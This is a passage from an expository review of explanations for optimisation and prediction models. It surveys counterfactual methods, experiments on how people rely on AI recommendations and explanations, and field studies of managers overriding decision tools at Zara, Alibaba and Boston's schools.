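Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues add a type of explanation for people who have no alternative plan in mind. The explanation is a nearby context in which the current plan would be worse than the best one by at least a chosen percentage. In the workshop, the plan of 10 chairs and 15 tables stops being the best when a chair earns more than 60, but it isn't 5% worse than the best plan until a chair earns about 67. An owner for whom reorganising production is expensive may care more about the second figure.

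### When the decision changes what customers do

In the examples so far, the plan doesn't affect the forecast, but a company that opens a shop changes where people go. *Relative Explanations for Contextual Problems with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger, 2025) extends context counterfactuals to this case. The person asking can specify a set of acceptable plans, such as any that opens site 3, instead of a single plan. The method assumes that the company already has a correct model of how customers choose.

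In their small example, a company can open two of three sites and has two competitors. Opening sites 1 and 2 attracts 1.88 of four customers on average. The researchers ask what would have to change for a plan with site 3 to attract as many. One answer is to raise site 1's attractiveness score from 0 to 0.35 and open sites 1 and 3. If the search also penalises large shifts in customers' choices, the answer is to raise site 2's score to 0.479 and open sites 2 and 3.

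The first change doesn't make it optimal to open site 3 instead of site 2, although Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger write that it does. A more attractive site 1 would also help the original plan, which would then attract more than 1.88 customers, so the company would still leave site 3 closed. This is a relative counterfactual in Kurtz and colleagues' sense, which need not change the decision, as in the clinic example.

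The computation is also much harder. With 200 customers and eight of 20 sites to open, the search reached the one-hour limit on all ten test problems without the penalty on customer shifts, and on eight of the ten with a small penalty. A search that stops early can still return a valid explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is the nearest one.

### Tracing a changed plan

Each kind of explanation covers a different part of the system. For the workshop's switch to 20 chairs, they might give these answers:

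| Explanation | Part covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the forecast | Forecast | The promotion added 28 to the forecast |
| Ranges and shadow prices | Plan, taking the forecast as given | The old plan is best only up to 60 per chair |
| Counterfactual for the optimisation model | Plan, taking the forecast as given | If a table earned 44, the old plan would still be best |
| Context counterfactual | Forecast and plan together | Without the warm weather, the old plan would still be best |
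| Decision-value attribution | Forecast and plan together | The promotion and the weather each add 25 to expected earnings |

When a plan changes overnight, the owner first needs to know which part to examine. The simplest way to find out is to restore yesterday's numbers one by one, solving again after each change. Suppose a worker is also away, so the workshop has only 36 hours.

| Forecast per chair | Hours | Best plan |
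|---|---|---|
| 30 (yesterday) | 40 (yesterday) | 10 chairs, 15 tables |
| 30 (yesterday) | 36 (today) | 12 chairs, 12 tables |
| 65 (today) | 40 (yesterday) | 20 chairs |
| 65 (today) | 36 (today) | 20 chairs |

Restoring the hours does not change today's plan, but restoring the forecast puts tables back in it. The change in the forecast therefore caused the switch to chairs, even though the missing hours alone would have ruled out yesterday's plan. The owner can test a change of goal in the same way. If someone had changed the objective to making as many pieces as possible, restoring the forecast would not change the plan, because earnings would no longer appear in the objective.

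Restoring one input at a time, like deleting one feature at a time, can mislead if two changes are each enough to alter the plan. With a forecast, a set of limits and an objective, there are only eight combinations of old and new, so an analyst can try them all if the model solves quickly. The analyst should also check for a tie, in which yesterday's plan is still allowed and earns as much as today's. These checks are possible only if the company saves the forecasts, limits and objective along with each plan.

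## Experiments with people who are shown explanations of predictions

A bank can test whether an explanation matches its model without involving staff, but to find out whether the explanation helps loan officers, it has to show them the explanation and see what they decide. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, mostly with members of the public recruited online, on tasks such as pricing flats and solving mazes.

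### Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy

Suppose an officer sees a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant, along with an explanation. An experimenter can test whether she understands the model, for example by asking her to predict its next output, and can use a questionnaire to measure whether she trusts it. The experimenter can also count how often she follows the model's recommendations and how often her final decisions are right.

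An explanation can improve trust, reliance or understanding without improving the other two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Someone may follow a system she distrusts because she has no choice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories. Readers understood the predictive model's reasoning much better than with the raw values, but this didn't affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

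Following a model is good only when the model is right. If it is right in a share $p$ of cases, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r,$$

where $a$ is the share of right recommendations that she follows, and $r$ is the share of wrong ones for which she finds the right answer herself. Following a wrong recommendation is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

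Suppose an explanation makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, she gains 9 points of accuracy on the right recommendations and loses 1 on the wrong ones. The explanation seems to have helped a lot, though she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanation would not change her accuracy.

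Agreement with the model's recommendation also doesn't prove that it influenced the officer, because she might have refused the applicant anyway. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore made their own decision before they saw the recommendation. The experimenter can then look only at cases where the two differ, and check whether the officer switched when only the model was right and kept her decision when only she was right.

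### What the explanation adds to the prediction

People who get an explanation nearly always get a prediction too, and the prediction alone may improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Of the 6-point gain, 5.2 points came with the prediction, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly credit the map with the whole gain.

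Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of seeing a model's answer from the effect of seeing an explanation by showing them one at a time. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered or text written by a language model.

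| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The sample is small, and people who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

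A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each kind of help to a separate group of 20 people. The model was right on six of the ten puzzles. People who didn't see its predictions got 24.6% right, and the four groups that did got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw only predictions did not differ significantly from those that also saw a text, a heat map or the model's probability for each possible answer. When the model was wrong, people who read the text found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, and people who saw probabilities did so in 37.5%. That difference could matter in a hospital, but the overall comparison between groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and groups of 20 are too small to detect modest effects.

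The model in these puzzles was far better than the people, so they had good reason to follow it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, instead used models about as accurate as the people they helped, on three datasets. A person and a model of similar accuracy can do better together than either does alone, if each catches some of the other's mistakes. The teams did do better, but explanations didn't increase the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

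*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, found hints of a better pattern. When the prediction was wrong, people's confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without. When the prediction was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the standard errors are large, and the two groups' accuracy followed similar trends.

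### A clear model and a flat with three bathrooms

If a post-hoc explanation adds so little, a model that people can read directly might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear model.

In the first experiment, four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features of each flat, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats with all eight features listed, and the versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary flats. Any difference in how people treated those predictions therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

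People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights were in theirs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On ordinary flats, people would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

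The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by 700,000 dollars, which is far too much for a one-bedroom flat. People who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed the reason for the mistake.

The later experiments looked for the cause:

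| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the odd flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No |
| 4, ordinary version | 397 | Two-feature models only, and no guessing of the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, with a message that the flat was unusual | No |

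Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the flat. The warning and having to estimate the price first both brought their attention back to it. Another possibility is anchoring, which means staying too close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who understood the model well would have started from a figure that was too high. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

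The third experiment also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the way, so the model's advice has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

Readable models may still be useful despite these results. The researchers designed the odd flat by reading the model's weights and noticing the large weight on bathrooms. An auditor with a few hours could do the same, but someone paid 2.50 dollars to price a dozen flats may not try. The experiments also tested only one kind of model, and only with lay people. Those given the two-feature model could see six other features that it didn't use, which may have made it look crude.

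The third experiment raises the possibility that estimating first makes people more alert to errors. If it does, experiments that require this step may underestimate how often people follow wrong predictions when software shows the prediction straight away.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and people may decide it isn't worth it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an explanation of a calorie estimate might list the ingredients of a meal, but a person would still have to guess the calories in each and add them up.

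If a recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong and a correct answer is worth 50 cents, checking the recommendation is worth at most 10 cents. If a correct answer is worth 1 cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and almost nobody would bother. An explanation can make people more likely to check only by making the check easier.

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

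| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not detectably in smaller ones |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | Over-reliance was lower with a highlighted path than with written directions such as "left, up, right" |
| How obvious the mistake was | 286 | None of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall followed a wrong suggestion |
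| Bonus per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower for 50 cents than for 1 cent |

*Some people count in more than one row.*

The path saved people little work in the small mazes, where they could easily find the exit themselves, but a lot in the large ones. The written directions contained the same path, but people had to trace it square by square, and over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation. In a fifth experiment, the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to 76 people. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

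Someone who notices that a path crosses a wall can rule out one exit, but she hasn't solved the maze. If she then picks another exit at random, she has a one-in-three chance of being right. She no longer counts as over-relying, even if her new answer is wrong. In the large mazes, highlighted paths also increased the share of correct answers, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

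The highlighted path is an unusually helpful explanation because it is evidence for the answer. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the system found it. The workshop's shadow prices are similar, since anyone can use them to check that no plan earns more than 900. A feature attribution for a loan doesn't let the officer check the recommendation in this way. "Income added 30 points" may describe the model accurately even if the applicant is going to default. The officer still has to assess the applicant herself to judge the recommendation, although the model was supposed to save her that work.

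An attribution lets people check a prediction quickly if it shows that the model used something absurd, such as an account number. But most wrong predictions probably don't have such an obvious sign. In the maze experiments there was always one, because the researchers made every wrong path cross a wall.

A larger reward won't necessarily help people judge a model's recommendations if they have no good way to check them. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in pictures of artificial creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from a model that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target. (Everyone actually received £4.50.) The high-stakes group took longer to decide but followed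 wrong recommendations more often.

Johnson suggests that the pictures may have been too ambiguous for people to be sure of their own judgement, so under pressure they deferred to the model. In a maze, people who make the effort can find out whether they or the model is right. The bonuses also differed, since maze players earned one for each correct answer. The picture experiment included no explanations, so it doesn't show whether a good one would have helped the high-stakes group.

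Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people follow fewer correct recommendations. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user preference might choose badly.

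### Explanations written by language models

Large language models usually generate reasons with their answers. Because these reasons are fluent, they may seem plausible even when they don't reflect how the model produced the answer or when the answer is wrong.

Marusich and colleagues tested how much persuasive writing matters. They had the language model GPT-4o predict whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. It also explained each prediction in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of 320 people saw 20 cases from one of the two datasets, with either the prediction alone or the prediction and one style of explanation.

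None of the explanation styles had a significant effect on accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and extremely persuasive ones did not increase reliance further, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

People followed a fairly accurate model more often, but their accuracy didn't rise. This may be because, as Marusich and colleagues found, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it fits the other findings. In the groups that saw persuasive explanations, 23% of people were more accurate than the model, compared with 30% of those who saw only predictions,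 although that difference was not statistically significant.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions along with prepared answers attributed to a fictional language model. They varied whether each answer was right, came with an explanation, and had links to sources. Explanations again made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

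Sources may have worked better than explanations because they give the reader something outside the model to check. People also followed a wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when they saw no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

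The clearest success for explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues, who repeated their puzzle experiment with logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. Eighty people in four groups took part, and the model was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the prediction | Followed the model when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
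| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both middle columns, so they did more than persuade people to agree. The accuracy formula gives 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%, as shown in the last column. Only the group that saw these explanations beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The group that saw only predictions would have been more accurate if it had accepted all of them.

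The results may differ from those for the visual puzzles partly because written arguments are easier to check. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the wording of a logic question, but has to translate a text about a visual pattern back into shapes. But that should also have helped readers of the expert explanations, who did much less well. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of the two may be a misprint. It would be worth repeating the experiment with more people before anyone designs a product around it. Even the best group left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

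### Pooled results

Single experiments on mazes and flats can't show what usually happens. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. Johnson cites a more recent meta-analysis, which suggests that teams of people and AI often perform worse than one or the other would alone. This is a reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations because it concerns teams in general.

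Raees and Papangelis sorted the results of their 22 experiments by the type of help people received, but did not pool the numbers. Showing important features, similar examples or the model's uncertainty had no effect on how well people distinguished right from wrong advice. Making people think harder or giving them a second opinion helped.

An average near zero could mean that explanations have little effect on any task, or that they help in some tasks and do harm in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues favour the second interpretation, and the results from their mazes and from the logic questions both support it. A bank can't tell from the average whether explanations would help or harm its lending decisions. It could test this by giving some officers the prediction alone and others the prediction with the explanation, then comparing their decisions, particularly on cases where the model was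 wrong.

The bank would also have a reason to use its own officers as participants, because the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. An experienced officer may notice errors that a novice would miss, or she may be so sure of herself that she ignores good advice. Seven experiments also used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

Studies with professionals also have weaknesses. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared three types of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But its 118 participants weren't clinicians, and every group received some explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heat maps high ratings for trust and clarity, but a survey like that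 doesn't measure whether their diagnoses improved.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on users

Moshkovitz and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analysed 617 papers on explaining models published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users.

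A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about them. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the percentages are approximate. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11% better describes the work of people who invent explanation methods than research on explanations as a whole.

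In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, only about 12% had evaluated their explanations in a user study, although 59% wanted the explanations to increase trust. About 44% had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

Most of them still found explanations helpful, and they may be right, since many were looking for patterns in data or debugging a model. A developer who gets a misleading explanation can run the model again, which the participants in most of these experiments couldn't do. But enthusiasm alone is weak evidence that explanations help. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood and misused.

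## How managers and planners use optimisation recommendations

Suppose the workshop's model recommends 10 chairs and 15 tables, worth 900, and the manager overrides it. If she makes 12 chairs and 12 tables because the van holds only 12 tables, she is correcting for a limit the model leaves out. If she makes 20 tables and no chairs because a table earns more than a chair, she is losing money for no good reason. The company's records would count both as overrides, and by the model's figures both look like mistakes, costing 60 and 100 respectively.

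Researchers cannot observe what a rejected plan would have earned, so they have to infer people's reasons for overriding recommendations from the pattern of overrides, or change the tool and see what happens.

### What developers hear from the people they work for

Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, whose accounts suggest that clients judge a model by the plans it produces and seldom by reading it. One developer, who worked on course schedules, said the best way to get criticism was to show people a proposed schedule and let them ask whether it would work for them. Others used small examples or drawings, because larger plans were hard for anyone to follow.

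Developers check their own models in a similar way. They run what several called "sniff tests", looking over a plan for anything absurd, such as a delivery scheduled before its pickup. One developer first runs a model with no constraints, then adds them one at a time to see whether the plan changes as expected. So a written model helps people find errors, but often only after a solver has used it to produce a plan that someone with local knowledge can criticise.

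Keeping stakeholders involved takes a lot of discussion. One developer said that "if you leave them behind, they have zero trust in the model". Another developer's clients didn't use Python or Gurobi, so the team built them a tool in Excel. The clients could use it, but its plans were somewhat worse because Excel's weaker solver could only approximate the answer.

The interviews are weak evidence about users because Lawless and colleagues did not interview managers or the people who carry out the plans. Six of the 15 developers they interviewed were PhD students. Developers may also hear more from clients who object to a plan than from those who quietly ignore it.

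### Three models of the same market

Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, ran an experiment on why managers dislike decision support systems (DSSs) that would improve their results. Their explanation, set out in an earlier working paper, *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006), involves three models: the manager's mental model, the model in the software, and the true process that produces the results, which nobody fully observes.

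A manager choosing which customers will get a catalogue may give most weight to how much each customer has spent, while her software gives most weight to how recently they bought, so the two will recommend different customers. Even if the software is right, she has no way to make sense of its list, and the conflict makes her less certain about what to do. Most research in the field tries to make the software's model more accurate, but Kayande and colleagues wanted to bring the manager's understanding closer to that model.

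One study tested two kinds of feedback on a direct-marketing problem. The first showed how much better the manager could do, such as "You could earn 20% more." The second showed how to correct the manager's thinking, such as "Give more weight to recent purchases." The researchers expected that people given only the first kind would try harder without knowing what to change. They expected that people given only the second could follow the hints without thinking, so the benefit would disappear when the hints stopped.

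Kayande and colleagues report that the two kinds of feedback together moved people's thinking towards the model, while either alone had little effect. People whose thinking moved also rated the system more highly. ESSEC Knowledge's *Using Feedback to Build Trust*, from the business school of one of the researchers, adds that participants rated their own effort, the usefulness of the guidance and their confidence in their decisions.

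This is some of the best evidence that a manager's understanding of a decision model can be improved, and that her understanding affects whether she values the model. But the argument assumes that the model is accurate and much better than the manager's own thinking. In the workshop, feedback that moved the manager towards the model would teach her to ignore the van.

### Clearance prices at Zara

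The most detailed field evidence comes from the fashion retailer Zara. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe a tool they designed with the company's pricing team. The tool forecasts demand during the end-of-season sale, then uses an optimisation model to search for the prices that bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in Belgium and Ireland, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

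Zara then introduced the tool in other countries and let managers override its recommendations. The company expected managers to follow them because their pay rose with the revenue they generated. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines managers' decisions during the autumn-winter sale of 2010, before Zara changed the tool's screen. Stores were owned by Zara in some countries and by a franchise in others.

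| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Often the tool recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. This fits the managers' earlier rule of cutting a price if the stock wouldn't otherwise run out by the end of the sale. That rule can reduce revenue. If 70 of 100 coats would sell at 40 euros and all 100 would sell at 25, cutting the price brings in 2,500 euros instead of 2,800.

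Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were more likely to deviate from recommendations when stock would last longer. Each extra week of stock raised the probability by about one percentage point in both groups of countries. Managers had also tended to merge price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Each extra category in a product group raised the probability of deviating by 2.6 points in Zara's own stores but lowered it by 1.5 points in franchises, perhaps because franchise managers were happier to hand over a complicated task.

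On this evidence, most overrides came from an old habit rather than from private knowledge, but I would be more cautious about any single override. A manager who cuts a price when sales are slow may be too worried about leftover stock, but the forecast may also have been too optimistic, in which case the cut could be right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that they can't prove which bias caused the overrides, and Caro helped design the tool.

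The managers could enter a different price and see the tool's new revenue forecast. This what-if analysis of the plan they preferred gave them a kind of explanation, but many still chose their own price. The screen also kept the old figures for stock and speed of sales prominent, so the managers could keep using their old rule.

In 2011 Zara changed the tool's screen to show each manager the sale's revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect on how often franchises followed the tool's recommendations. In 2012 Zara added the manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. Compared with Zara's own stores, franchises then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often.

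Neither change explained how the solver set a price. The second let managers tell whether their revenue figure was good or bad, which may have made the tool's goal more meaningful to them than the stock figures. However, Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. The managers who had followed the tool least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, and those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this movement could be unusually low and high figures returning towards the average.

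Revenue relative to initial stock was higher in 2013 than in 2010, but other things may have changed in those three years. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed its model instead of trying to change people's behaviour, as Zara had with its managers. Alibaba's software gives warehouse workers instructions on which items to pack in which box and in what order, and is designed to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer when they did.

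They distinguish two reasons why workers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes a worker has a better solution because she knows something the software doesn't, such as that a soft item can be squashed. At other times the instructions are too difficult or tiresome to carry out exactly. For example, seven items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and a worker who can't find it will start again with a larger box.

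Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. Among the packages the new software targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Nobody had to explain anything to the workers. The original model had left out how hard a box is to pack, which the company could learn from the workers' behaviour even if no worker mentioned it. A planner who treated every deviation as disobedience would have missed this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite several studies, including one of hydropower, in which researchers improved an algorithm after finding out why users deviated from its recommendations.

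### Orders, stock and the value of an override

Managers don't always use their discretion over stocking decisions well. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field study of store managers who could override a system's order recommendations, found that they kept postponing orders when the system told them to order, and rushed to order when it didn't. It attributes this to behavioural biases. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80% of an inventory tool's recommendations a year after the company introduced it. They also list a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, on merchants who could override a data-driven tool, among the studies that link deviations to worse outcomes. Even if results were worse on average, some of the overrides may have been right, and the merchants may have understood the tool.

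Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments at a large European online retailer, covering around 700,000 products whose prices were set by an algorithm but could be overridden by people. Some overrides improved the company's results and others harmed them, so the average effect of overrides can mislead. Because the researchers could predict which overrides would help, a company could allow those and block the rest.

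This approach is attractive, but its predictions have to come from past overrides. If the workshop gets a smaller van next month, a system that has learned to reject the manager's changes might block a correction that is now needed. A learned model would also determine when she may override the optimisation model, and she might reasonably want that explained too.

### New start times for Boston's schools

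The goal was fairly uncontroversial in these companies, but not in Boston. In December 2017 the city's public schools announced new start times for the next school year, worked out using an optimisation model built by MIT researchers. The stated aims were to start teenagers later, since early starts reduce their sleep, to avoid young children finishing late in the afternoon, and to spend less on buses.

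By these measures the new timetable was much better than the old one. Most high school pupils would have started after 8 am. But it would have changed the times of most of the city's schools, and many young children would have started and finished much earlier. Parents protested, and the school system withdrew it the same month.

A school bus serves several schools in turn, so they can't all start at the best time. Suppose one bus serves a high school with 600 pupils and a primary school with 400. One school has to start at 7:30 and the other at 8:30, and the high school currently starts first. If the model counts one point for each pupil with an early start, the current timetable scores 600 and swapping the schools scores 400, so the model will swap them.

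Now suppose it also counts $w$ points for each pupil whose start time changes, because families have arranged jobs and childcare around the old times. The swap then scores

$$400 + 1{,}000\,w,$$

which is worse than 600 if $w$ is more than 0.2. Someone who thinks that disrupting a family is a quarter as bad as an early start should keep the old timetable. Someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should change it. No solver can work out which of them is right.

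Written goals and a published timetable made this sort of argument possible. A parent could look up one school's new time and see how it would affect her working day. She could also ask why the city gave so much weight to teenagers' sleep, without needing to understand how the software searched for a timetable. But knowing the goals didn't make people accept them, and it didn't settle who should choose the weights. People objected to the times themselves, so the protests would probably have been much the same if a neural network had produced the same timetable.

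A counterfactual such as "Your school could keep its present time if the city ran two more buses" might have helped a little, by giving parents something specific to ask for. It would have been more useful before the announcement, while the city could still change the goals. Two of the MIT researchers, Delarue and Martin, later wrote with Lian about interactive optimisation for school schedules. Lawless and colleagues cite that work to support the point that exchanging information between people with different expertise slows a project down, although going faster in Boston didn't save much time.

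### The missing experiments with planners

None of this evidence directly tests the explanations that optimisation researchers have proposed. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* argues that people who can't follow a model will distrust it, and quotes a warning that "disclosure alone does not guarantee that anyone is paying attention". It recommends simple rules instead, partly because studies of route choice show that travellers navigate by a few landmarks and seldom take the optimal path. That is a good reason to expect such rules to suit people, but the experiments measure the quality of the plans they produce, not whether a driver or planner understands them. Fellahi likewise tested whether his software reports shadow prices correctly and runs what-if questions quickly, but not whether managers make better decisions with the answers.

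Lawless and colleagues mention research by Liu and colleagues on how feedback can adjust users' trust in solvers to a suitable level. But no published experiment appears to give working planners a simple rule, a shadow price or a counterfactual and measure whether their plans improve. None appears to compare an optimisation model with an explained neural network on the same planning task either, so claims that people understand one better than the other rest mostly on what the models look like.

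Researchers could give every planner the same recommended plans, but tell some that a solver had produced them and others that a neural network had. The first group would see the goal, the limits and the shadow prices, and the second would see feature attributions. Two more groups would be told the same about where the plans came from but get no explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label. Half of the plans would be sound, and the other half would ignore something the planners had been told, such as the size of the van. The researchers could count how often each group kept the sound plans and repaired the others, and measure how much the repaired plans earned.
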